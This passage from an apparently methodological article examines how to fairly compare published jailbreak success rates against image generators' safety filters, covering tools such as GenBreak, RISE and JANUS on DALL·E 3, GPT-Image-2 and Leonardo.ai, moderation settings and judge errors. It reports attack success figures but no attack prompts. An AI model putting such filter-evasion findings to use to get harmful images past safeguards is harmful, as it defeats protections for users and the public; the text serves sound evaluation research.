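GPT-Image-2 also has a "low" moderation setting, which Kharlapenko and colleagues describe as much more permissive than the default they used. They don't give rates for the same prompts on both settings, so the size of the difference is unknown. In their experiment with a single filter threshold, a stricter setting reduced several tools' success rates to zero. Two rates for "GPT-Image-2" could therefore differ greatly because of the moderation setting, even if the same tool produced both on the same day.

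The date of a test matters because companies change their services without renaming them. This may be why Zheng and colleagues report two different success rates for JANUS on DALL·E 3. The share of its prompts that passed the text filter also differed, at 12.98% in one place and 9.28% in another. On Stable Diffusion, whose published parameters don't change, that share was 94.25% both times. A change to OpenAI's filters between the two tests would fit this pattern, though a fresh run of the tool or a reporting error could also explain it.

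A tester comparing two tools can avoid most of this problem by alternating the tools' prompts on the same service over the same few days.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general test for when attack success rates are comparable. They treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates a population's views. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, how several tries combine into one result, which harmful requests the test is meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources.

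They then set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Comparing GenBreak's success rate on one try with JANUS's rate within eight tries fails it too.

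Failure rates for different categories of harm often can't be compared either. OpenAI's failure rates of 0.52% for sexual prompts and 0.35% for political ones don't show which safeguard is better, because one list of prompts may be harder than the other. The rates would be comparable if each list were a fair sample of what users ask for, but OpenAI wrote its prompts to be difficult.

The second condition, *measurement validity*, requires each rate to be a good estimate of the probability it is supposed to represent. Either the judge or the prompts can make the estimate a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to break. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven requests were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such a list is weak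 evidence that a model is unsafe.

Using the same procedure on two systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each of two equally vulnerable systems, yet reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The procedure also doesn't always have to be identical. A test in French and a test in English need different prompts, but they can still measure the same thing.

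Few published comparisons of image generators would fully meet both conditions, but a single confirmed violation still shows that a service can fail.

### GenBreak and RISE on Leonardo.ai

GenBreak's success rate for nudity on Leonardo.ai is 70% on one try, according to its classifiers, and RISE's is 40.1% within three tries, after human review. These rates can at least be converted to the same number of tries.

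RISE's one-try rate depends on how much its prompts varied. If they were all equally likely to work, a three-try rate of 40.1% would correspond to about 16% on one try. If every successful prompt worked every time, the one-try rate would also be 40.1%. The same two assumptions give a range for GenBreak within three tries:

| | One try | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GenBreak, according to its classifiers | 70% (published) | 70–97% |
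| RISE, after human review | 16–40% | 40.1% (published) |

GenBreak's rate is higher on either basis. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the interval around GenBreak's 70% runs from about 60% to 78%, but errors by its classifiers could. GenBreak's lead over the top of RISE's one-try range would disappear if people rejected 30 of its 70 successes. They would have to reject 54 to erase its lead over the bottom of that range.

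Even if GenBreak's higher success rate were confirmed, it would not show that GenBreak is the better tool. RISE's rate includes its early attempts, when it was still learning about the service, while GenBreak was fully trained before its test. Leonardo.ai may also have changed between the two tests, and RISE had a narrower target, counting only explicit female nudity.

Kharlapenko and colleagues could replace the 16–40% range with a single figure by publishing the verdict on each of the three images per prompt. GenBreak's 70 successes still need human labels. The difference in test dates is harder to fix, because someone would have to run both tools on the current service with the same number of requests and the same judge.
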